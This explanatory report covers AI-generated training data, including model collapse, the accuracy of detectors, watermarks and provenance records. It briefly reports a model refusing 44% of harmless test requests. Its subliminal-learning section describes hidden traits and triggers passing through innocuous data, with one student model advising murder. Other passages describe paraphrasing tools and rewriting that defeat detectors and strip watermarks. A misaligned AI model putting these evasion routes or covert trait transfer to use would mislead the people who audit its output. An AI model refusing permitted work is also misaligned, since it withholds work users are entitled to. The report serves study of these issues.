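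A developer who generates the text controls how much of it goes into training. The Meta study could compare shares of 33% and 67% because the researchers knew the origin of every document. With text from the web, the share depends on what the crawler collects.

Developers can also check what they generate, for example by running a program to see whether it works or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Checking works when it adds information that the model didn't already have. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. That leaves 57 right answers and four wrong ones, so the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 93%. If the checker makes similar mistakes to the model and accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the share rises only to 64%.

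Some evidence suggests that selection can prevent collapse. Drayson and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Feng and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, in which models trained only on selected synthetic samples did about as well as models trained on the original human data. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, proved that a filter can keep a model's estimates close to the truth without ever-larger datasets. The proof assumes that each round of filtering pulls the estimates back towards the truth, which is hard to achieve. To do this, the researchers train the filter on early samples that a person or a program has labelled as good or bad. Their experiments start from a simple normal distribution.

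No comparable check exists for most essays, reviews or news articles. A quality check can also reduce variety if it mainly accepts common answers.

### Which model wrote the text?

Even a perfectly accurate "AI-made" label omits which model wrote the text, and that affects training. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on answers from a Llama model, from four different models or from people. Compared with training on Llama's answers alone, training on answers from four models narrowed the fine-tuned models' output less and left them better at predicting human text. Human answers preserved the most variety. Developers who have to use AI text therefore have a reason to mix sources, which requires knowing which model wrote each text.

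A more surprising reason to keep such records is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to owls and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. Students could also pick up harmful traits, and one advised a user to murder her husband.

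Those numbers contain no visible reference to owls, so a quality check would pass them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same internal structure can best imitate those numbers by shifting in the same direction, which also makes it prefer owls. The same direction may represent something else in another model.

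Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. The effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt, the instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the training prompt and 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training.

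*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect after training all of a model's parameters and, contrary to earlier results, between different models. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and how large the increase was in those cases. Pythia and OLMo are families of small open models.

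| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

With number sequences, the risk is greatest when the teacher and student are the same model, but there is some risk with different models too. When the student was also given the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next word, identical models had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues mostly tested harmless preferences in small models, and some of their strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that abilities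 and hidden triggers can also transfer, although the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up.

These results matter most to a developer who trains a new model on the output of its predecessor. If the predecessor had a harmful trait, removing every harmful sentence from its output might not stop the new model from acquiring it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and blocks such transfer without reducing performance on the intended task, but a developer would still need to know which datasets to suspect. A useful record would therefore list the model and version that wrote the text, along with any instructions or extra training it had received. The risk is probably smaller for ordinary web pages, which come from many models with different instructions, but none of these experiments measured it.

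## How well can detectors separate AI text from human text?

The best detectors now recognise about 97% of unedited AI text in English and almost never flag human writing. Open detectors, which anyone can run for free, make many more mistakes on ordinary web pages. All detectors perform poorly on very short passages and on text that a person and a model wrote together, and rewriting software can get AI text past leading commercial detectors. Where AI text is rare, half of even a good detector's flags may be wrong. These errors matter less for estimating how much of a collection is AI-made, because analysts can correct the total for known error rates.

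### Two main designs

A trained classifier learns the difference from examples:

1. The developer collects texts by people and texts by models, often on the same subjects.
2. A neural network gives each text a score, and training adjusts the network until AI texts score higher than human ones.
3. The developer chooses a threshold, for example the score that only 1% of a separate set of human texts exceed.
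4. The detector flags any new text that scores above the threshold.

The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero are trained classifiers. Pangram's developer has released a smaller open version, which classifies English text as human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated.

A perplexity-based test needs no labelled examples. It relies on the tendency of AI text to have low perplexity. Perplexity also depends on the subject, since an odd topic makes any text harder to predict. Binoculars, an open detector, therefore uses two related language models and calculates:

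score = perplexity / cross-perplexity

Cross-perplexity measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other model for the same text. It is high when the subject makes the next word hard to guess. Binoculars gives a low score to text that is more predictable than its subject would suggest, and flags it as AI-generated.

A classifier can detect many habits of style but may fail on text unlike its training examples. A perplexity test doesn't rely on those examples, but it can mistake very predictable human writing for AI text.

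### Accuracy on unedited text

A general-purpose model can now detect AI text from a simple prompt. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with trained detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram flagged none as AI and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but the results show general-purpose models matching its product, which does little to promote it.

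General-purpose models have improved quickly. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, little better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time.

At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. At those rates, checking the 5.1 million web pages in the study by Visokay and colleagues would cost about $140,000 with GPT-6.1 Sol or $1.9 million with Pangram, if the pages were as long as the test documents. Cost is one reason large studies still use open detectors.

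A general-purpose model used to detect AI text may also recognise the writer. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous, unpublished reviews from ICML 2020. A conference that screened its reviews with such a model could expose its reviewers.

### From test collections to web pages

Good results on a test collection may not carry over to the web. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of the open Pangram detector so it flagged 1% of human-written test texts. On web pages from before 2022, nearly all human-written, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests page templates caused many of them.

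To check that these were false alarms, the researchers ran the commercial Pangram 4 on a random 20,100 of the old pages. The open detector had flagged 1,593 of them, or 7.9%. Pangram 4 flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593. Both detectors come from the same company, so the name "Pangram" alone is little help in judging how far to trust a result.

The open detectors also make different mistakes. These are their false positive rates on English-only pages from before 2022:

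| Type of page | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900 to 1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Over 1,800 characters | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |

Sensitivity is harder to measure on the web, because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be AI-written. The two detectors caught 72.0% and 72.7% of the texts in a standard AI-written collection. But when Visokay and colleagues fitted their statistical model to the web pages, Binoculars seemed to flag AI and human pages at nearly the same rate, which would make it almost useless there. Their estimate of the share of web pages that are AI-written therefore relies mostly on the open Pangram detector.

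Commercial detectors don't always agree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had classified as human-written and half as AI-generated. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, nearly all from the AI half. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 78.4% of the articles in that half and 98.4% in the human half. Russell and colleagues think the detectors differ in how they treat text that mixes human and AI writing. Without knowing who wrote the articles, we can't tell which detector was right.

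An ordinary set of news articles would produce fewer disagreements, because far fewer than half are AI-generated. In the newspaper study, Pangram classified about 17 articles as human-written for each one it classified as AI-generated. At that ratio, the same agreement rates would give about 27 disagreements per 1,000 articles. However, of the articles that GPTZero flagged as AI-generated, Pangram would classify about a quarter as human-written.

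### Short texts and other languages

Short texts give detectors little evidence. The open Pangram detector needs at least 50 words, and Visokay and colleagues measured error rates only on texts of at least 500 characters, or about 80 English words. Most product reviews are probably too short for these error rates to apply. Combining many reviews into one document doesn't solve the problem, because the detector then classifies the document as a whole.

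Detectors also miss more AI text in languages other than English. In a collection of texts in eight non-English languages, Binoculars detected 15.1% of the AI texts, the open Pangram detector 36.3% and Pangram 4 70.8%. The collection's AI texts come from 2023 models, and it leaves out widely used languages such as Spanish, French and Japanese. A detector's rate in any one language could be much higher or lower than these overall figures.

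Machine translation can hide AI text too. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and found that Pangram's AI scores fell by 13% on average. Translation was much more likely to change an article's label from AI to human than from human to AI. All the translations were AI output, but Pangram's scores apparently depend more on how the original was written.

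### When a person and a model share the work

For text of mixed authorship, accuracy depends on what counts as AI text. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026), 99 people wrote texts in an editor that recorded every change and every request to a model. This produced 362 usable texts, of which 95 were written without AI. Because the researchers knew the origin of each word, they could put different questions to the same detectors. The table shows how often the detectors wrongly answered "yes":

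| Question | Pangram | GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did AI write at least half of the document? | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| Did AI write at least half of this sentence? | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Did AI do more than polish this sentence? | 60.1% | 54.3% |

These rates are much higher than the near-zero rates on purely human text, partly because the researchers counted every answer other than "human" as a flag. A document that was 40% AI-written could be counted as a false positive even if the detector had correctly detected the AI text. They also counted it as an error when GPTZero gave no verdict on a sentence.

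The last row is the most relevant to rules like ICML's Policy B, which allowed polishing but not drafting. A detector's only input is the finished sentence, which doesn't show what the writer asked the model to do. The developers didn't design their detectors to make this distinction, so the poor result is unsurprising.

The two designs differ most on texts that people wrote with AI. Visokay and colleagues ran open detectors on the 258 such texts in this collection, in which a model had typically produced about three-quarters of the words. The open Pangram detector flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%. An operator who wants to find any AI involvement would prefer Pangram's result, but one who allows some AI help might find it too strict.

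Detection rates also depend on the prompt. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% of the same two groups. These rates are far above the roughly 3% that Saha and colleagues found for carefully polished peer reviews.

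The instructions probably explain much of this difference, because Karr and colleagues asked the model for better, more human-sounding prose and required at least some changes. They call these edits light, but their prompt allowed extensive rewriting. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the detectors were correctly detecting the model's influence on the wording, and flagging an edited abstract is a mistake only if the rules allow that kind of help.

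Detecting AI ideas is a separate task from detecting AI text, and it matters for the loop in which a journalist writes up ChatGPT's list of films without AI help. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. In a small sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-made in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. At least one model can therefore do this for fiction, but a list of ten films offers much less evidence than a story.

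### Rewriting to avoid detection

People can buy software that rewrites AI text to hide its origin. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written abstracts through one such tool, Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero flagged no more than 4% of them. Before the rewriting, Pangram had caught 97% of the abstracts that Gemini had written from scratch.

The test covered one rewriting tool and an older version of Pangram, and the researchers did not check whether the rewritten abstracts were still accurate. A newer detector might recognise the tool's output, and a newer tool might then evade that detector. But someone who uses AI without disguising it is currently more likely to be flagged than someone who pays to hide it. An operator who punishes people based on flags alone would therefore mostly catch those who made less effort to hide their AI use.

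Earlier detectors had the same problem. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used a small model to paraphrase AI text. The AUC of DetectGPT, a perplexity-based method, fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where 50% is no better than guessing. A trained classifier from OpenAI held up better, with its sensitivity falling from 100% to 92% at a false positive rate of 1%. Public access to a detector helps people evade it. When the researchers could check ten paraphrases of each text and submit the one with the lowest score, the classifier's sensitivity fell to 80%.

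### New models

A detector can also fail on text from a model not represented in its training data, and its accuracy on familiar text is a poor guide to how well it will do on such text. The open Pangram detector was trained on part of one of the collections that Visokay and colleagues used. Its sensitivity to fully AI-generated English text was 0.90 across all the collections and 0.73 with that one excluded.

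*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) tests detectors separately on unfamiliar models, prompts and types of text. A detector that works on text from a new model may still fail when someone asks a familiar model to write in an unusual style.

The leading detectors seem to handle text newer than their training data reasonably well so far. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 200 stories published by people or generated by models after the detectors' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. They also collected 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in the study. The leading general-purpose models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of them. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, since all of the detectors could miss text from the same new model.

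### Who gets wrongly flagged?

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between writers. In a 2023 study that Schnell (2026) discusses in *Who Wrote This?*, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. The likely reason was low perplexity, because people writing in a second language may use a narrower and more predictable vocabulary. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%.

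Newer detectors may not be biased against second-language writers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. The false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for people who had taken an English-language test. But the programme was selective, so these applicants' English was probably better than that of many second-language writers.

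A detector can flag one group more often because that group uses AI more, rather than because the detector makes more errors on its writing. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. It had flagged the two groups at similar rates on essays from before ChatGPT, so most of this gap probably reflects a difference in AI use.

Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts. They suggest that detectors react to long words and academic vocabulary, which are associated with higher scores. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so the field's style alone doesn't seem to cause many false alarms. With only 74 abstracts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. The rest of the gap may come from theologians using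 AI more.

A detector with a low average false positive rate can still be unfair to an individual. It may repeatedly misclassify the same person's natural style as AI, so a second flag on that person's work adds little evidence that they used AI.

### What the theoretical limits show

No detector can separate two sources that produce the same texts equally often. Total variation, or TV, measures how far apart two sources are:

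TV = ½ · Σ |H(x) − A(x)|

The sum runs over every possible text x. H(x) is the probability that a human writer produces that text, and A(x) is the probability that the AI does. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. As Schnell explains, if both sources are equally common, even the best possible detector has an error rate of ½ · (1 − TV). At a TV of 0.8, for example, it gets 10% of texts wrong.

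Sadasivan and colleagues used TV to set a ceiling on any detector's AUC:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.68. Sensitivity also can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV, so catching 90% of AI text while flagging only 1% of human text requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The formulas hold for any detector, but they don't give the value of TV for real text. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV would shrink as models got better at imitating people. They supported this with experiments on artificial data and on GPT-2, but acknowledged that measuring TV for real text is extremely difficult.

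Recent results suggest the opposite for ordinary AI text. If a detector flags 97% of AI texts and almost no human ones, the second limit implies that TV is at least about 0.97 for that collection. Models have become far more capable since 2023, but their default style can still be distinguished from human writing. One possible reason is that developers train chatbots to give helpful answers, which is a different goal from imitating the full range of human prose.

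This doesn't guarantee that detection will stay easy. Someone could train a model specifically to imitate people, and a rewriting tool may bring AI text closer to human text. But even if a tool evades Pangram, TV may not be near zero, because a better detector might still find a difference.

A small total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text matters less if the detector sees many texts from the same source. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, proved that unless the two distributions are identical, enough samples make detection as accurate as desired. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV².

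Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts, and the posts don't otherwise differ. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1. A detector is right 55% of the time with one post, about 84% with 100 independent posts from one account, and about 99.9% with 1,000.

This helps someone looking for automated accounts, the example Chakraborty and colleagues give, but it helps little with a single essay or review. The calculation also assumes that one source wrote all the samples, so it doesn't apply directly to an account whose owner writes some posts and has a model write others.

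Another difficulty, raised by Schnell, is that human writing has no single distribution. A novelist and a scientist working in a second language write very differently, and AI text varies with the model and the prompt. A high TV between one pair of sources is weak evidence of a high TV between another. The theory therefore neither rules out nor guarantees reliable detection, and each new use needs its own test.

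### How many flags are correct?

Sensitivity and the false positive rate measure how often a detector flags texts already known to be AI-made or human-written. An operator needs to know the chance that a flagged text is AI-made, which also depends on prevalence, the share of all checked texts that are AI-made.

Let p be the prevalence, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. AI texts with a flag make up ps of the collection, and human texts with a flag make up (1 − p)f. This gives:

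share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A similar calculation covers the texts without a flag, which an operator might treat as human:

AI share of the "human" pool = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The next table shows both for an imaginary detector with s = 0.9 and f = 0.01:

| AI share of the collection | Flags that are correct | AI share of the "human" pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
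| 1% | 48% | 0.1% |
| 24% | 97% | 3% |
| 50% | 99% | 9% |

If 1% of a collection is AI-generated, removing the flagged texts would barely increase the share of human text, which is already 99%. The flags are much more reliable when 24% is AI-generated, roughly the prevalence on the web.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct can vary widely within one dataset. The open Pangram detector's false positive rates on old web pages, combined with the prevalence estimates for August 2026 and an assumed sensitivity of 0.72, imply that about 89% of its flags on English-only pages would be correct, but only 39% of those on pages that mix English with another language. If an operator used the same rule to remove flagged pages from both groups, most of the mixed-language pages removed would be human-written.

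For training data, the second formula matters more. At a prevalence of 24% and with f near zero, filtering with a sensitivity of 0.9 reduces the AI share to about 3%. With the open Pangram detector's non-English sensitivity of 0.363, the share would fall only to 17%. If everyone used a rewriting tool and sensitivity fell to 0.04, the share would be 23%.

Filtering can reduce error by a larger percentage than it reduces the share of AI text. In the linear models of Dohmatob and colleagues, the lasting error from AI data is proportional to the square of its share. Reducing the share from 24% to 3% would cut that error by about 98%, while reducing it to 17% would cut it by about half. This assumes that the AI text the detector misses is no more harmful than the rest.

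Requiring two detectors to agree makes false alarms rarer. Visokay and colleagues found that the errors of the open Pangram detector and Binoculars were almost unrelated on 1.77 million old English and bilingual pages. The open Pangram detector alone flagged about 10% of these pages, but only 0.3% were flagged by both. But the pair also misses more AI text than either detector alone. On the standard collection of AI texts, 58% were flagged by both detectors, while each detector alone flagged about 72%. The loss would probably be much greater on web pages, where Binoculars performs poorly.

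These calculations are still needed when a detector reports a percentage. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might be a probability, the share of sentences that look AI-written, or just a rescaled score. Even if it is a probability, it depends on the prevalence the developer assumed. A teacher whose students rarely use AI should trust it less than one whose students often do.

### Correcting an estimate for a whole collection

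Detector errors are easier to deal with when nobody has to judge individual texts. If a detector flags a share q of a collection, those flags include correct and incorrect ones:

q = ps + (1 − p)f

Solving for the prevalence gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose a detector with s = 0.72 and f = 0.045 flags 200 of 1,000 pages. The formula gives a prevalence of 23%, or about 230 AI-written pages. The detector caught about 165 of these and missed 65, and its other 35 flags were mistakes. The operator now has a better estimate of the total but still doesn't know which flags are wrong.

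The corrected estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the sensitivity in this example were 0.66, the estimate would be 25%, and if it were 1, the estimate would be 16%. Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram detector's sensitivity ranged from 0.66 to 1 across different collections of English text. When s is close to f, the formula divides by a number near zero, so a tiny error in either rate can change the estimate drastically.

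False positives are easier to measure than missed AI text, because old texts provide a supply of human writing. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) measured the false positive rate, f, on scientific papers from 2020 to 2022. It assumed that the detector missed no AI-written papers, which simplifies the formula for their share to (q − f) / (1 − f), where q is the share of papers flagged. If the detector did miss some, the estimate is too low.

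Visokay and colleagues corrected for both false positives and missed AI text. They let the false positive rate vary with a page's language, length, type of domain and position in the network of links. With a single average rate, they would have counted the many false alarms on bilingual pages as AI text. They estimated sensitivity from collections of known AI text and included the differences between the results from those collections in their uncertainty.

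Web pages from before 2022 will remain available for measuring false positives, although human writing may change over time. Measuring sensitivity takes more upkeep, because it requires new examples of AI text in every relevant language each time people switch to new models.

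## Can records be marked at their source instead?

AI companies can mark text while a model writes it, and EU law now requires them to. A mark in a long, unedited passage is strong evidence that a particular company's model helped write it. But a missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, because rewriting or translation can remove a mark and many models never add one. Signed metadata can record where an image or document came from, but it is easily lost. Archives from before ChatGPT are good evidence of human writing, but they can't grow. A verified account shows who posted a text, but that person may not have written it.

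### Recording origin instead of guessing it

An ordinary detector relies on style, so it works only as long as people and models write differently. A watermark could still work even if a model wrote exactly like a person, because the company that runs the model adds a signal to the text that only someone with the company's secret key can test for.

The two methods also make different mistakes. With a watermark test, as with ICML's hidden phrases, the chance of a false match hardly depends on a person's writing style. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that the evidence of bias against second-language writers therefore doesn't apply directly to watermarks. But a watermark test checks for only one company's key. If it finds no match, the text may have come from a person, from another company's model, or from the same model and then been heavily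 edited.

### How a text watermark works

Google's translation watermark of 2011 chose between finished sentences. Today's watermarks act on each token (a word or part of a word) as the model picks it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple version:

1. Before each new token, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to seed a random number generator.
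2. The generator selects a share q of the model's vocabulary as "favoured".
3. The program raises the model's scores for the favoured tokens by a fixed amount, and the model picks its next token as usual.
4. To test a text, someone with the key rebuilds the list for every position and counts the favoured tokens.

The boost often determines which word is chosen when several fit equally well, but it has almost no effect when one word is nearly certain, such as "Kong" after "Hong".

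A writer who doesn't know the key will use favoured tokens at a rate of about q. If g of a text's T tokens are favoured, the test statistic is:

z = (g − qT) / √(Tq(1 − q))

The numerator is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the denominator is how much the count typically varies by chance. In the paper's example, q is 0.25 and the text has 36 tokens, so about nine should be favoured by chance. The actual count was 28, a surplus of 19. The typical variation is √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 2.6, so z is about 7.3.

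Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that the probability of getting such a result by chance is 6 in 100 trillion. That figure comes from a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate this far from the average. An exact calculation gives about 1 in 20 billion, which is still negligible.

At a threshold of z = 4, the false positive rate should be about 3 in 100,000, and the test caught 98.4% of 200-token texts when q was 0.5. Repetition can distort these figures. Each time a text repeats a phrase whose second word happens to be favoured, the surplus of favoured words grows, so the researchers suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

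### Why length and editing matter

If a share p of the tokens is favoured, the formula becomes z = (p − q) · √T / √(q(1 − q)). The score grows with the square root of the length. With q = 0.5, the average score reaches 4 at these lengths:

| Share of favoured tokens | Tokens needed |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 45 |
| 65% | 178 |
| 60% | 400 |
| 55% | 1,600 |

Halving the surplus of favoured tokens quadruples the amount of text needed to detect the mark. Editing can easily remove more than half the surplus, because a changed token loses its own signal and also changes the favoured lists for the tokens after it.

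Suppose an editor replaces 25% of the tokens at random. If each list depends on one earlier token, 56% of the tokens (0.75²) keep their signal. If each list depends on four earlier tokens, the usual number for Google's watermark according to *Watermarking* (2026), only 24% (0.75⁵) keep it, and the test needs about 18 times as much text as it would without the edits. Real edits tend to cluster in a few sentences, which removes less of the signal.

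### The watermarks now in use

Google's version, SynthID-Text, draws several candidate tokens at each step with the model's usual probabilities, without raising any of the model's scores. The key and the preceding tokens determine pseudorandom numbers for each candidate, and the candidates compete in a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins each match. The detector averages these numbers across the tokens in a text. In the setting that Google tested on live users, the watermark replaces only the source of randomness and leaves the probability of any single response unchanged.

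Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. The company compared nearly 20 million live responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings with and without the watermark. Outsiders can't repeat that comparison, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the open version on two small models. The watermark changed prose no more than a different random seed did. The share of working computer programs fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with one model and did not fall with the other.

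Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text that applies to every Claude model released since 2 August 2026. The watermark applies worldwide, and users can't turn it off. OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would carry it in the EU within weeks, and that business customers anywhere could switch it on for selected models.

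The published detection rates differ widely, even at the same false positive rate of 1%:

| Watermark and text | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open SynthID-Text, answers to general questions | 39% | 56% to 59% |
| OpenAI's textGrain, psychology | About 80% | About 95% |

This doesn't establish that OpenAI's method is better, because the tests used different models and texts, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simpler detector than the trained one Google distributes. Both tests show that length matters. Two hundred tokens is about 150 words, and most product reviews are shorter.

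Watermarks are even harder to detect in code. In the SynthID-Text experiment, the AUC for code was 0.55 to 0.57, barely better than guessing, and more than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. OpenAI also found "substantially lower" detection rates for text with little freedom in word choice, such as mathematics.

### Editing, translation and proofreading

The detection rate for OpenAI's watermark drops to 17% after someone changes 25% of the words, according to Rijo's headline. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), a toolkit version of SynthID detected its watermark in 59 texts, and a full paraphrase removed it from 58 of them. But that version had detected only 20% of its own texts before paraphrasing, so many of the 59 may have been close to the threshold. The paper also cites a 2025 test in which the detection rate was 49.8%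 after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

Anthropic says light editing probably won't fully remove Claude's mark, but a complete rewrite will. The Next Web (2026) objects that the mark therefore catches honest users and misses deliberate evaders, who can ask a second model for a rewrite. Detectors have the same weakness.

A watermark can also end up in human work. If Claude translates a person's article, it chooses every word of the translation, so the whole text carries the mark. Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that Anthropic had warned that proofreading alone could trigger a detection. But Anthropic later explained that light corrections may leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected.

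A mark is therefore evidence that a model chose some of the words, but not of whose ideas they express. A filter based on watermarks could remove a novelist's work because a model translated it, and keep an AI-written article because someone had paraphrased it.

### Models without a mark

SynthID-Text adds its watermark as the program picks each token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose files are free to download, controls that step and can leave the watermark out. Researchers can train a model to produce a watermark by itself, but someone with the files could weaken that watermark by training the model further.

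The EU has a voluntary code of practice on marking AI content. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two Chinese developers of leading open-weight models, or xAI, whose model writes Grokipedia. These three companies may still mark their output, since the legal duty doesn't depend on signing the code.

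Incomplete coverage greatly limits what a filter can do. Suppose 24% of a collection is AI-made, half of that comes from watermarked models, and the tests find 80% of the watermarked text. Removing everything they find would still leave the collection about 16% AI-made.

### Who can check for a mark?

Search engines and review sites mostly can't use these watermarks yet. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic offers its detector to groups including select enterprises that need to check their own Claude output, and plans to widen access. Each company has its own key, and Nemecek and colleagues found no shared way to check for every company's watermark.

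Without the key, it is hard to tell even whether a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, repeatedly asked Claude models to write a number and then choose one of four words. A watermark should make the choice depend on the preceding digits. A published version of this test detected no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

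A redesigned test found a strong dependence in Fable and almost none in two older Claude models. Desyatirikov still called the result inconclusive, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests and the refusals varied with the digits. An unwatermarked open model also showed a dependence of about the same size. Better evidence came after Anthropic listed the two older models as marked, when one of them showed the same pattern as Fable without any refusals.

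Even with access to every key, checking text against all of them would produce more false positives. If ten companies' detectors each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, about 9.6% of human texts would trigger at least one detector (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Text from a single company is also rarer than AI text in general, which makes each flag less reliable. If 2% of a collection came from OpenAI's watermarked models, and the detector caught 80% of it with a 1% false positive rate, only about 62% of the flags would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but miss more AI text.

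### Signed metadata

Files can carry a signed statement of their origin. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers, photo-editing programs and AI companies use. In outline, it works like this:

1. The program that makes a file writes a statement, such as "made with Claude", and calculates a short digital fingerprint of the content.
2. It signs both with a private key.
3. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, then recalculate the fingerprint to see whether the content has changed.

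A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key made a particular statement about the exact content signed. Whether the statement is true depends on the signer. For example, a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image.

The metadata is stored alongside the content, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the original statement. Converting a file can remove the metadata, and some sites strip it from uploaded images. Copying a paragraph from a signed document into a web page leaves the signature behind. Once the metadata is gone, AI-generated content looks like any other unsigned content.

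OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to images since 2024. In May 2026 it also began adding a SynthID watermark, which can survive some steps that remove metadata. Plain text on a web page usually has no file of its own to carry a signature, so C2PA can help image search engines more than review sites.

### Archives from before ChatGPT

An operator can also look for evidence that a person made a record. For old text, the best evidence is a copy that an archive saved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The date must come from the archive, because a website can put any date on a page. Common Crawl's snapshots meet this condition, and a commercial detector flagged almost none of the Common Crawl pages from before 2022 as AI-generated.

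That check can't prove the archive is purely human. Automatic translations were already common in some languages by 2011, and a detector built for chatbot text may not recognise them. An old archive also has no facts, products or slang from later years, so a developer can use it to preserve older human writing but can't train an up-to-date model on it alone.

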